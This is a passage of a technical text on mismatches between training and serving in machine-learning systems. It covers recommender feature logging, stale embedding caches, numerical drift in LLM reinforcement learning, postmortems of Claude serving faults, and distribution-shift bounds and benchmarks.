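A recent system at Taobao, described in *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026), combines shared code with logging. Its language model takes a shopper's query and history and generates codes for products the shopper may want. Training and serving read the same two configuration files, which specify how features become the model's prompt. One setting determines whether to fill an empty value or leave the feature out, so the two sides can't handle it differently. The files still have to name separate data sources for live requests and for training, so the engineers also log the raw features from live requests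 and replay them in training. They had considered the more common approach of filtering old records by request time, but it took a lot of work and still left mismatches when the two sides processed data differently. With logging, more than 99% of features match.

### Histories too long to copy

Logging every input takes a lot of storage when one of them is a user's whole history. *USDB* reports that the longest histories used by ByteDance's recommendation models grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025. At 100 bytes per action, a history of 100,000 actions takes 10 megabytes. If that user's app makes 20 requests a day and the log stores the full history each time, the log grows by 200 megabytes a day for that user, and almost all of it is copies of the same actions.

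Guo and colleagues at Meta estimate that with very long histories, storing and preparing this data for one product would take more power than the GPUs that train the model. Both companies therefore log only the most recent actions in full, with a note of which older actions the model received. When a training job uses an example, it fetches the older actions from a single shared copy.

The difficulty is that some actions arrive late. A phone may lose its connection, or a signal about how long somebody watched a video may take hours to come in. In ByteDance's example, the actions have numbers that give the time when they happened, and the system also records the order in which they arrived:

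| Time of action | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Actions 4 and 5 had not arrived when the model made its prediction, so its input was 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. The log stores actions 6, 7 and 8, along with the history's time range, 2 to 8. A training job that later fetches everything in that range also gets 4 and 5. Filtering by action time cannot remove this time travel, because the extra actions fall in the middle of the history. *USDB* therefore stores the latest arrival number at the moment of prediction, here 7, and the training job drops actions with higher arrival numbers.

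ByteDance's engineers checked how often the rebuilt history matched the original exactly. Over two hours, 97% to 100% of histories matched with arrival numbers and 16% to 25% matched without them. The lower rate may reflect few errors, because one wrong action spoils a match. If histories contained 2,950 actions, the average the engineers use in one calculation, and one action in 2,000 were wrong at random, about 23% of histories would match completely. The engineers measured matching and storage, but not how much accuracy the models gained, so the benefit to users remains unclear.

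In the same calculation, the log kept only about 196 of the 2,950 actions, or 6.6%. One policy in production saves the latest day in full, which covers most late arrivals and the time engineers usually need to notice and repair an outage. But the shared copy must also keep old versions. If the system first recorded 2 seconds of watching and later corrected this to 5, a training job must use the 2 for any prediction made before the correction.

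In Meta's simpler version, Guo and colleagues treat older history as fixed, so the log needs only its start time, end time and length, plus an optional checksum to confirm that the rebuilt history is right. Late arrivals mostly fall in the recent part, which the log saves in full. Older history can still change when content is deleted, because the system rebuilds its shared copy every day and removes actions that involve deleted posts or accounts, as privacy rules require. A history rebuilt after such a deletion can therefore lack an action that the model used.

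The method cut the data written to the shared training set by 46.2%. Training jobs read 47.7% to 70.3% less from that set, depending on the model, but they now also have to fetch the older history. For the model with the longest histories, these extra reads equaled 62.7% of the original volume, almost offsetting the 70.3% reduction. Guo and colleagues argue that the new store delivers 3.4 times as much data for the same hardware, so the extra reads should need about as much hardware as 18% of the original reads. Loading each batch took 9.7% longer for that model and 26% to 36% less time for the two with shorter histories.

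Accuracy was about the same as with full copies for histories of 256 to 4,000 actions, the range in which Meta could run both. The main benefit came from longer histories. On one platform, extending them from 4,000 to 64,000 actions improved the model's error measure by another 1.2%.

### A stale cache inside the model

Even when training and serving use identical features, they can use different copies of the model's own intermediate results. An early ranking stage in Instagram Reels, Meta's feed of short videos, has to score about a thousand videos per request within tens of milliseconds. The model's item tower turns a video's features into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model combines with information about the user. Running the item tower for every video on every request would take too long, so Meta computed the embeddings in advance and cached them.

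Na, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Layer*, measured the resulting skew with normalised entropy, or NE:

NE = (average log loss of the model) / (log loss from always predicting the overall rate)

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Normalized entropy (NE) divides the model's log loss by that of always predicting the event's average rate. Lower is better, and an NE of 1 means the model does no better than that constant guess. If people reshare 10% of videos, always predicting 10% gives a log loss of 0.325, so a model with a log loss of 0.26 has an NE of 0.80. The division makes it easier to compare tasks with common events to tasks with rare ones.

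The training-serving gap is the difference between the two NEs as a share of the one in training:

gap = (NE in serving − NE in training) / NE in training

Na and colleagues measured NE in training and in serving over the same period, because people's behavior varies with the time of day. The gap was 5% to 12%, depending on what the model was predicting. If a model has an NE of 0.80 in training, a 12% gap raises it to about 0.90 in serving, and the model loses half of its advantage over a constant guess.

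There were three causes. Training always used the latest version of the item tower, whereas the cached embeddings came from a version that could be hours old. Training also read features from a live log, while the embeddings for serving used a data warehouse that ran hours behind and recorded some features differently.

The third cause was missing embeddings. Training ran the item tower every time, so an embedding was always available. In serving, about 4% of videos weren't in the cache, and the system typically gave them a fixed low score or left them to a later stage. The problem was worst for new videos. Only 10% to 20% of those less than 15 minutes old were in the cache, so many had little chance of being shown.

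Meta replaced the cache with a table that belongs to the model. During training, the item tower writes each new embedding into the table, and the rest of the model learns from the values stored there. The servers read from a copy of the table, which receives updates every 15 seconds. Videos without training examples also pass through the item tower, so the table covers them too. If a video still has no embedding, the model scores it from a few general features, such as who posted it.

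| What the model predicts | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether later stages will select the video | 12.11% | 1.64% | 86% |
| Whether the user will reshare it | 5.24% | 3.42% | 35% |

Na and colleagues give three reasons for the remaining gap. First, the servers round embeddings to 8 bits to save space but the training system doesn't, a kind of numerical difference that also affects language models. Second, an embedding is already slightly old when a server reads it. Third, the model still isn't trained on videos that lack an embedding. Na and colleagues don't explain why the reshare task kept about two-thirds of its gap, so the 86% shouldn't be used to predict results for other models.

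In an A/B test, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, and people spent 5% to 6% more time on new videos. These gains came partly from better agreement between training and serving, but also from the new table, which holds 50% more videos than the old cache, gets updates in about 20 seconds instead of five minutes, and gives every video a proper score. The cost of training and publishing the model fell by 30%, because Meta no longer needs a separate system to compute embeddings, and the cost of serving stayed the same. Most of the other remedies need extra storage or computing to keep training and serving consistent.

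The engineers can now also test a model offline with the embeddings from the table, including any that are old or missing, so their test scores include an error they could previously measure only after launch.

### Skew among other failures

Most failures of machine-learning systems have more ordinary causes. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to review outages in one of Google's largest and oldest training pipelines. According to Huyen's *data distribution shifts and monitoring*, 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), another summary from inside Google, attributes 30% of failures to machine learning itself and 40% to the difficulties of running any system across many computers. Typical causes were overloaded servers, badly tested releases and programs that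 interacted in unexpected ways.

These figures are a good reason to check the ordinary software first, but they probably understate skew, because the review counts only outages, which are failures that somebody noticed. Nothing broke visibly in the Google Play case, and such a problem could last for years without entering an outage report. The categories also overlap, since Huyen's examples of failures outside machine learning include incorrectly joined data from several sources, which can easily give a model the wrong features. Huyen also thinks that internal errors, such as missing values filled in wrongly or an outdated model version, cause a large share of the apparent changes in the world that show up on monitoring dashboards.

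Some mismatches between training and serving cause visible outages. In O'Reilly's guide, Google's engineers describe one that affected a service with users around the world. The new models relied on software features that the test version of the serving program had but the production version lacked, so the production program couldn't work with them. The engineers call this condition binary skew. It also slowed the rollback to an older model, which probably prolonged the outage. Google now encourages teams to check automatically that a model is compatible with the serving software, both before a launch and before a rollback.

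That check wouldn't catch a serving system that reads a zip code as a cost, because the software versions can still match. For such errors, the engineers recommend a "golden set" of queries with expected answers written by people. The team runs these queries through each new model and looks for changed answers. The queries need to go through the live lookup programs, since using features computed in advance would skip the faulty step. Even then, a bug like the −1 shows up only if the set includes some affected traffic, so teams also use automatic alarms that compare feature statistics across all requests.

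## Language models that run differently from how they were trained

A language model can behave differently in use than in training, even when it receives the right input, because the software that runs it may do the arithmetic differently from the software that trained it. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If two programs load the same weights (the numbers the model learned) but compute slightly different probabilities, they eventually pick different tokens, and their texts differ from then on.

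### Same weights, different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that has no value between 2 and 3. (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because 0.5 + 2 rounds down to 2 each time. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors, but each token takes billions of operations.

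The trainer, the program that adjusts the weights, has the whole text in advance and can process all its tokens at once. The inference engine, which runs the model, generates one token at a time. The two use different kernels, small programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, and these add numbers in different orders. Developers often also quantize the model for serving, storing its numbers in 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time.

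Even a single engine can give different answers to the same request, including when it always picks the likeliest token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load, rather than to the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations, which many engineers blame. An engine processes several users' requests in a batch, and many kernels add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy.

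Most of these differences are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs running an 8-billion-parameter model on a competition maths problem. The inference engine generated "The problem states that", but the trainer, using the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break in place of "that". At most other positions in the sentence, the two programs gave nearly the same probabilities.

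### When a model learns from its own answers

A reader would hardly mind which of those two sentences appeared, but the difference matters more in reinforcement learning, where the inference engine produces the training data. For each problem, the engine (here called the sampler) writes several answers, and another program gives each one a reward. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-reward answers more likely and sends the new weights to the sampler.

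The usual method, the policy gradient, assumes that the answers came from the model being updated, which is called "on-policy" training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that common systems break this assumption by generating answers with a fast inference engine and updating the model with separate training software. They found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

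The sampler may also have old weights. Some answers take minutes to write, while a long coding task can take hours, so many systems let the sampler carry on with its old weights instead of leaving expensive processors idle. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this delay from the arithmetic. They define the mismatch on a token as the logarithm of the trainer's probability, p(now), minus the logarithm of the sampler's, q. They then calculate a third probability, p(old), by running the trainer's software with the sampler's weights:

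log p(now) − log q = [log p(now) − log p(old)] + [log p(old) − log q]

The first bracket is the policy lag, which arises because the trainer has since updated the weights. The second is the numerical discrepancy between two programs running the same weights. If the three probabilities are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.49, the lag is 0.18 and the discrepancy is 0.02, for a total mismatch of 0.20.

To compare the effects of quantized and stale samplers, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Before this training, the model solved 8.2% of the test problems. After 40 steps, it solved 46.5% when trained with an up-to-date 16-bit sampler and 26.4% when the sampler was quantized to 8 bits. With a stale sampler, which kept its original weights for all 40 steps, accuracy fell to 0.2%, far below where it started.

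The quantized sampler's numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training, while the stale sampler's policy lag grew about a hundredfold. Policy lag compounds because it makes each update slightly wrong, which moves the trainer further from the sampler and increases the lag for the next update. The lag resets only when the sampler receives new weights.

### Two corrections

A small numerical discrepancy can still do harm, because the trainer gradually copies the sampler's errors. Suppose that at some point in an answer there are two possible tokens, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gradient pushes the log-odds of A up by 0.5 whenever A appears and down by 0.5 whenever B appears. If each appears half the time, the pushes cancel. But if rounding makes the sampler pick A 52% of the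 time, the average push is

0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02

Training makes A more likely although A is no better. The sampler then receives the new weights, adds the same rounding error and picks A even more often. Marek and Ryabinin call this push drift. It explains why a model can safely learn from text written by a different model but not always from a slightly distorted copy of itself. The learner settles when the model that wrote the text stays fixed, but the distorted copy changes with every update to the trainer.

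Many systems subtract the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward, which reduces drift but doesn't remove it. The expected reward is still above average after a promising start to an answer, so the trainer moves towards the sampler at that point. The trainer moves away from the sampler after a mistake, because the expected reward is then below average.

Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which calculates the average push at each point in the text (0.02 in the example) and subtracts it. This requires the sampler's probabilities for every token it could have picked. Storing them all would take about 20 terabytes for a typical batch, so the researchers record only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from the trainer's probabilities. Their runs took at most 1% longer.

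Yao and colleagues proposed the older correction, truncated importance sampling. It multiplies each token's contribution to the training update by the ratio p(now)/q. Using the full ratio would remove the drift exactly, but it would give rare tokens enormous weights. The method therefore caps the ratio, often at 2, which lets some drift back in.

Suppose now that A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and the trainer still gives each a probability of 0.5. The correct average push towards A is 0.25. The invented figures below compare a sampler with a small rounding error to one that is badly out of date:

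| Correction | Sampler picks A 52% of the time | Sampler picks A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.100 |
| Score centering | 0.2496 | 0.160 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Both | 0.250 | 0.210 |

Either correction works for the small error. With the stale sampler, score centering removes the drift but still measures the benefit of A in a sample where A is too rare. Importance sampling only partly corrects for that rarity, because the right ratio is 2.5 and the cap is 2.

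Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the accuracy of their small model:

| Correction | Quantized sampler | Stale sampler | Quantized and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

The gap between 43.2% and 46.5% may be due to chance, because the test had only 64 problems. Both methods also kept the model about as close to an on-policy model as two on-policy models were to each other.

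The two methods differ more under heavier quantization. Yao and colleagues report in a workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, that truncated importance sampling keeps training stable even under aggressive quantization. Marek and Ryabinin found a limit to this with a 30-billion-parameter model. With an 8-bit sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on its training problems. When they also cut the sampler's cache of intermediate results to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and importance sampling 51%. With a still coarser format, score centering reached 30% and importance sampling 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

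They chose such coarse formats because the effects of mild mismatch take too long to appear. They expect mild drift to build up in the same way over longer runs, which would explain why some teams report stable training with 8-bit samplers while others see runs diverge with 16-bit ones.

### When importance sampling stops working

Importance sampling also fails when the sampler is very stale, because a few tokens dominate the weighted average. This shows up as a drop in the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give an equally precise estimate. In a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues saw it fall below half of the batch at step 11, the same step at which training began to go wrong. By step 40 the model solved 0.5% of the problems, down from 33.4% before training.

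Their own method treats the two parts of the mismatch separately, applying centering to the numerical discrepancy and a clipped ratio to the policy lag. It also sends the sampler new weights whenever the effective sample size falls below half. With this method, the larger model reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training, and needed only one extra weight transfer per run. On the smaller model, the method did no better than the two older corrections combined (31.7% against 32.0%).

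The transfer was essential for the larger model. Without it, two of the three runs collapsed and the model wrote answers of about 26 tokens. The researchers' main measure of divergence from on-policy training did not detect the collapse, because they calculated the measure on text written by the stale sampler, and the model had changed on text that this sampler rarely wrote.

### Where the numerical mismatch arises

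In May 2026, Zhong and colleagues traced the numerical discrepancy to two sources. The training and inference programs implement the model separately, with different kernels, and even a shared kernel's results can vary with batch size. To test whether these differences alone can ruin training, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's model code and kernels and adds numbers in a fixed order. Its probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit.

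Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice, once with the inference engine VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used alternative. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its score on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534. Because only the engine differed, this is strong evidence that ordinary 16-bit rounding differences can make a long run collapse, even without the coarse formats that Marek and Ryabinin used.

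*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) examines how the differences between training and inference grow inside the model. It compares a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. A tiny rounding difference can make the router choose another expert, whose output may be quite different.

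The log-probabilities that the two programs gave to the same candidate token at the same position differed by more than 0.5 for 0.003% of candidates in the dense model and 9.87% in the mixture-of-experts model. The two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers and agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions.

But routing explains only part of the mismatch. Where the two programs chose the same experts in every layer, the typical difference was still about three times as large as in the dense model. Different expert choices earlier in the text may have contributed, but the researchers couldn't check this because all the earlier choices matched for only 0.25% of tokens. Zhong and colleagues also saw training collapse in a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, which has no experts to choose between. The two papers are therefore compatible. Kernels and rounding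 start the mismatch, and routing can greatly enlarge it.

Yu and colleagues used their measurements to improve the cap in importance sampling. A rounding difference that doubles the odds against a token changes the importance ratio to 1.9 if the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only to 1.01 if that probability is 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 therefore misses large errors on tokens the model is confident about. They replaced it with

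cap = 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p)

where p is the trainer's probability for the token. The cap is 3.07 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.23 for one with p = 0.9. (A small minimum for 1 − p stops the cap from acting on mere storage error.)

In tests on three mixture-of-experts models, this correction had the best average accuracy over five sets of maths problems. It raised the oldest model's accuracy from 31.0% to 34.8% and the strongest model's from 68.3% to 69.9%. With a fixed cap, the same two models scored 31.4% and 69.1%. Switching to a 16-bit format with finer rounding, which other researchers had recommended, made little difference (31.0% and 68.5%).

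Making the programs agree exactly would remove the need to correct for differences between them. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the teams behind vLLM and the training program TorchTitan did this for Qwen3-1.7B by checking every kernel. The model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward, but the run was 2.4 times slower. A system that lets its sampler fall behind still needs a correction, because exact agreement doesn't remove policy lag.

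### Faults in serving Claude

Serving software can change how a trained model behaves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own version of the serving software.

From August 5, the first fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming feature that allowed inputs of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some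 had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on TPU servers on August 25. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

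The third problem involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Claude's code calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the program could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the program sometimes excluded the most likely token from the choice. Anthropic had found this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

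In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it also affected some requests to two other models.

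Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so one wrong token partway through an answer may not make the final result wrong. The evaluations were also noisy. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, chance typically moves its score by 1.3 points. A fault that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower the score by less than one point. A test that never went through the faulty routing would not detect the fault.

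User reports were hard to interpret too. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so some people saw bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

The company fixed the routing and the TPU setting, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly slower. It added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Continuous evaluation matters most for the routing fault, which existed only in live traffic.

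### Claude Code in spring 2026

Similar complaints about Claude's performance were widespread the following spring, as Nolan (2026) reported on April 14, 2026, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again identified three causes. This time the causes were in the products built around the model, mainly Claude Code, and the inference software was working properly. Customers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

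On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model's reasoning sometimes ran so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.

The second change, on March 26, was meant to save computation. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model kept working without its reasons for earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Its weights hadn't changed, but it was missing part of its input, as a shop's model is when a lookup fails.

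This bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tested public versions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10.

The third was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that Claude Code puts before a user's request. From April 16 it told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and generally at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss. Engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and the engineers withdrew the instruction on April 20.

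Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release any change that might reduce quality gradually. More of its staff will also use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the one for testing new features.

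## How much accuracy is lost under shift

The losses described so far range from a 3% drop on one evaluation of Claude to the 40–45% that older image models lost on ObjectNet. Developers want to know the size of such a loss before they release a model, but measuring it directly requires correct answers for a sample of real cases. At that stage, they often have only the original test score and perhaps some unlabelled inputs from the place where the model will run.

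### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such information can guarantee. For models that answer a yes-or-no question, they proved that

error under Q ≤ error under P + D + λ

P is again the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. D measures how much the inputs differ between them. Any two models of the kind the developers are considering, such as two linear models, disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q. D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of models. Calculating D requires inputs but no labels.

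λ measures whether one model could do well in both places. It is the error under P plus the error under Q of the best joint model, the one for which this sum is smallest. If λ is large, no model of that kind is good in both places, and the developers can't expect to find a good one for Q by training on P.

The proof compares the developers' model with the best joint model. Under Q, the developers' model's error is at most the rate at which the two models disagree plus the joint model's error. That disagreement rate is at most D higher under Q than under P. Under P, the models can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no greater than the sum of their errors there. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

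The bound is usually far above the real error. Suppose the camera company's software answers a yes-or-no question about each photograph, and is wrong 6.25% of the time on the company's test and 17.5% of the time in use, where the share of photographs from other brands rises from 5% to 50%. If two candidate models agree on all the company's own photographs and disagree on all the others, D is 45 percentage points. If the best joint model is wrong on 4% of the company's photographs and 10% of the others, its error is 4.3% under P and 7% under Q, so λ is 11.3 points. The bound is then 62.55%, while the real error is 17.5% and random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

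With flexible models, D can be close to its maximum of 100 points. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network could almost always tell which of two hospitals an X-ray came from. Suppose one model uses this ability to output "yes" for X-rays from the first hospital and "no" for the rest, while another always outputs "no". They disagree on nearly all of the first hospital's images and almost none of the second's. The bound then exceeds 100%, although the model trained on NIH X-rays lost only 0.055 of AUC at Mount Sinai.

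Developers also have to estimate D from samples, which adds another term to the bound:

4 × √[(2d × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

In this bound, m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are. For linear models with 1,000 features, d is about 1,000. With 100,000 inputs from each distribution and a δ of 5%, this term alone is about 198 percentage points.

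The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong. If the correct answers for the same inputs change in deployment, D can be zero while λ is large, and λ can't be estimated without labels from Q. So a developer who compares only the inputs and finds no difference has no guarantee that the model will work.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Once developers have some labelled cases from use, they can measure the drop and look for its cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide it into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed answers for the same inputs. Answers can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places, so the method first builds a shared distribution S, in which each input has a weight proportional to

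P(x) × Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

This weight is high for inputs that are common in both places and zero for inputs that are missing from either. Suppose a model predicts whether someone has a job, and its only input is whether the person is younger or older:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the training state | 80% | 20% |
| Share in the new state | 20% | 80% |
| Share in the shared distribution | 50% | 50% |
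| Error rate in the training state | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate in the new state | 20% | 30% |

The average error is 12% in the training state and 28% in the new one. To divide the 16-point rise, start with the training state and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Average error | Due to |
|---|---|---|
| Training state's mix of people to the shared mix | 12% to 15% | Changed inputs |
| Training state's error rates to the new state's | 15% to 25% | Changed answers |
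| Shared mix to the new state's mix | 25% to 28% | Changed inputs |

Changed inputs therefore account for 6 points and changed answers for 10. With many features, nobody can list every kind of input. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from new ones, and give the most weight to the examples it classifies with the least confidence.

The researchers tested the method on US census data from 2018. A model trained in West Virginia predicted employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so two people with identical inputs had different chances of employment in the two states. The method attributed much of the drop to this change in the relationship between inputs and employment, and when the researchers added education, accuracy in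 Maryland rose to 70%. In a second test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under. Accuracy in the general population was 66%, and the method correctly attributed the drop to the change in inputs.

The Maryland result shows that "changed answers" may only mean that the model lacks an input. The split also depends on which features the analyst uses. Cai and colleagues examined a training method for satellite images that makes the network's internal features similar for old and new images. It reduced the loss from changed features but increased the loss from changed answers given those features, and the model did no better overall.

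### Which part is larger in tables of data

Changed answers seem to cause most large drops in tabular data, meaning data arranged in rows and columns, such as census records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to records of income, health insurance, house moves, taxi trips and road accidents. They found 169 pairs of a training population and a new one for which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these pairs, changed answers explained more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80%.)

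A model trained in California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in Puerto Rico. Differences in the relationship between people's characteristics and their income accounted for 89% of the loss. Some of the largest differences were among college-educated people in business and education jobs.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the reason. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, such as the state of the local economy, while a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to name the object in it. Covariate shift may therefore be a better description of many image problems than of tabular ones.

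The 87.2% describes only pairs with large drops, most of them between different places. Older tabular benchmarks compare demographic groups instead, for instance by training on white men and testing on non-white women. The researchers found that on those benchmarks the transferred model was nearly as good as the best one for the new group. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the study, and the main finding held up. In its August 2025 revision, which covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, changed answers are still the most common kind of shift.

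### Measured losses in WILDS

For images, text and other kinds of data, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Three of them give an idea of the losses:

| Task | What changes | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | The hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
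| Identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras | The cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | The years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Macro F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and gives every species equal weight however rare it is.

It is hard to get a fair estimate of what accuracy would be without the shift, because the new cases may be harder. In another WILDS task, models learn to find heads of wheat in pictures of European fields and are tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat would be harder for any model. Koh and colleagues therefore mixed some of the test regions' pictures into the training data and tested on other pictures from the same regions. Accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for a model trained without any pictures from those regions,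 so the 13.7-point gap reflects what was missing from the training data.

They did the same for land use. For tumours, the comparison figure comes from held-out tissue patches from the training hospitals, so part of the 23-point drop may be because the new hospital's images are harder to read. The tumour figures also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital.

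WILDS can't show how often a shift reduces accuracy, because its makers chose datasets where the drop was large. They left out several real shifts that made little difference, including a change of location for models that recognise objects from a car and a change of users for models that classify Yelp reviews. The models tested also date from 2020.

### Accuracy on the line

Developers usually choose the model with the best score on the original test. This would be a poor way to choose if accuracy in use were unrelated to that score, which the theoretical bounds allow. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether the two were related by training more than 3,000 models and plotting each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on the original test.

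The points often lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet and its replication and 0.984 for the satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, fell on the same line as neural networks. Training a model longer, using more data of the same kind or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it.

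The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which stretches both ends of the accuracy scale so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise. They represent two classes as round clouds of points. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. If a linear model was trained without any information about that direction, then with many features

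probit(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(accuracy on the original test)

The random movement hardly matters because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the direction the model uses. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on the original test gets 81.5% on the new data, and one with 95% gets 87.5%, so their ranking does not change.

Developers can use such a line to choose a model, but they can't predict how much accuracy they will lose without knowing its slope. To find the slope, they have to test some models on labelled data from the new distribution.

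### When the line breaks

The tumour slides were an exception even in the original study. Among models that were right on 95% of held-out tissue patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Tabular data produced more exceptions. Liu and colleagues tested 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, and give these results for seven shifts:

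| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed answers | R² |
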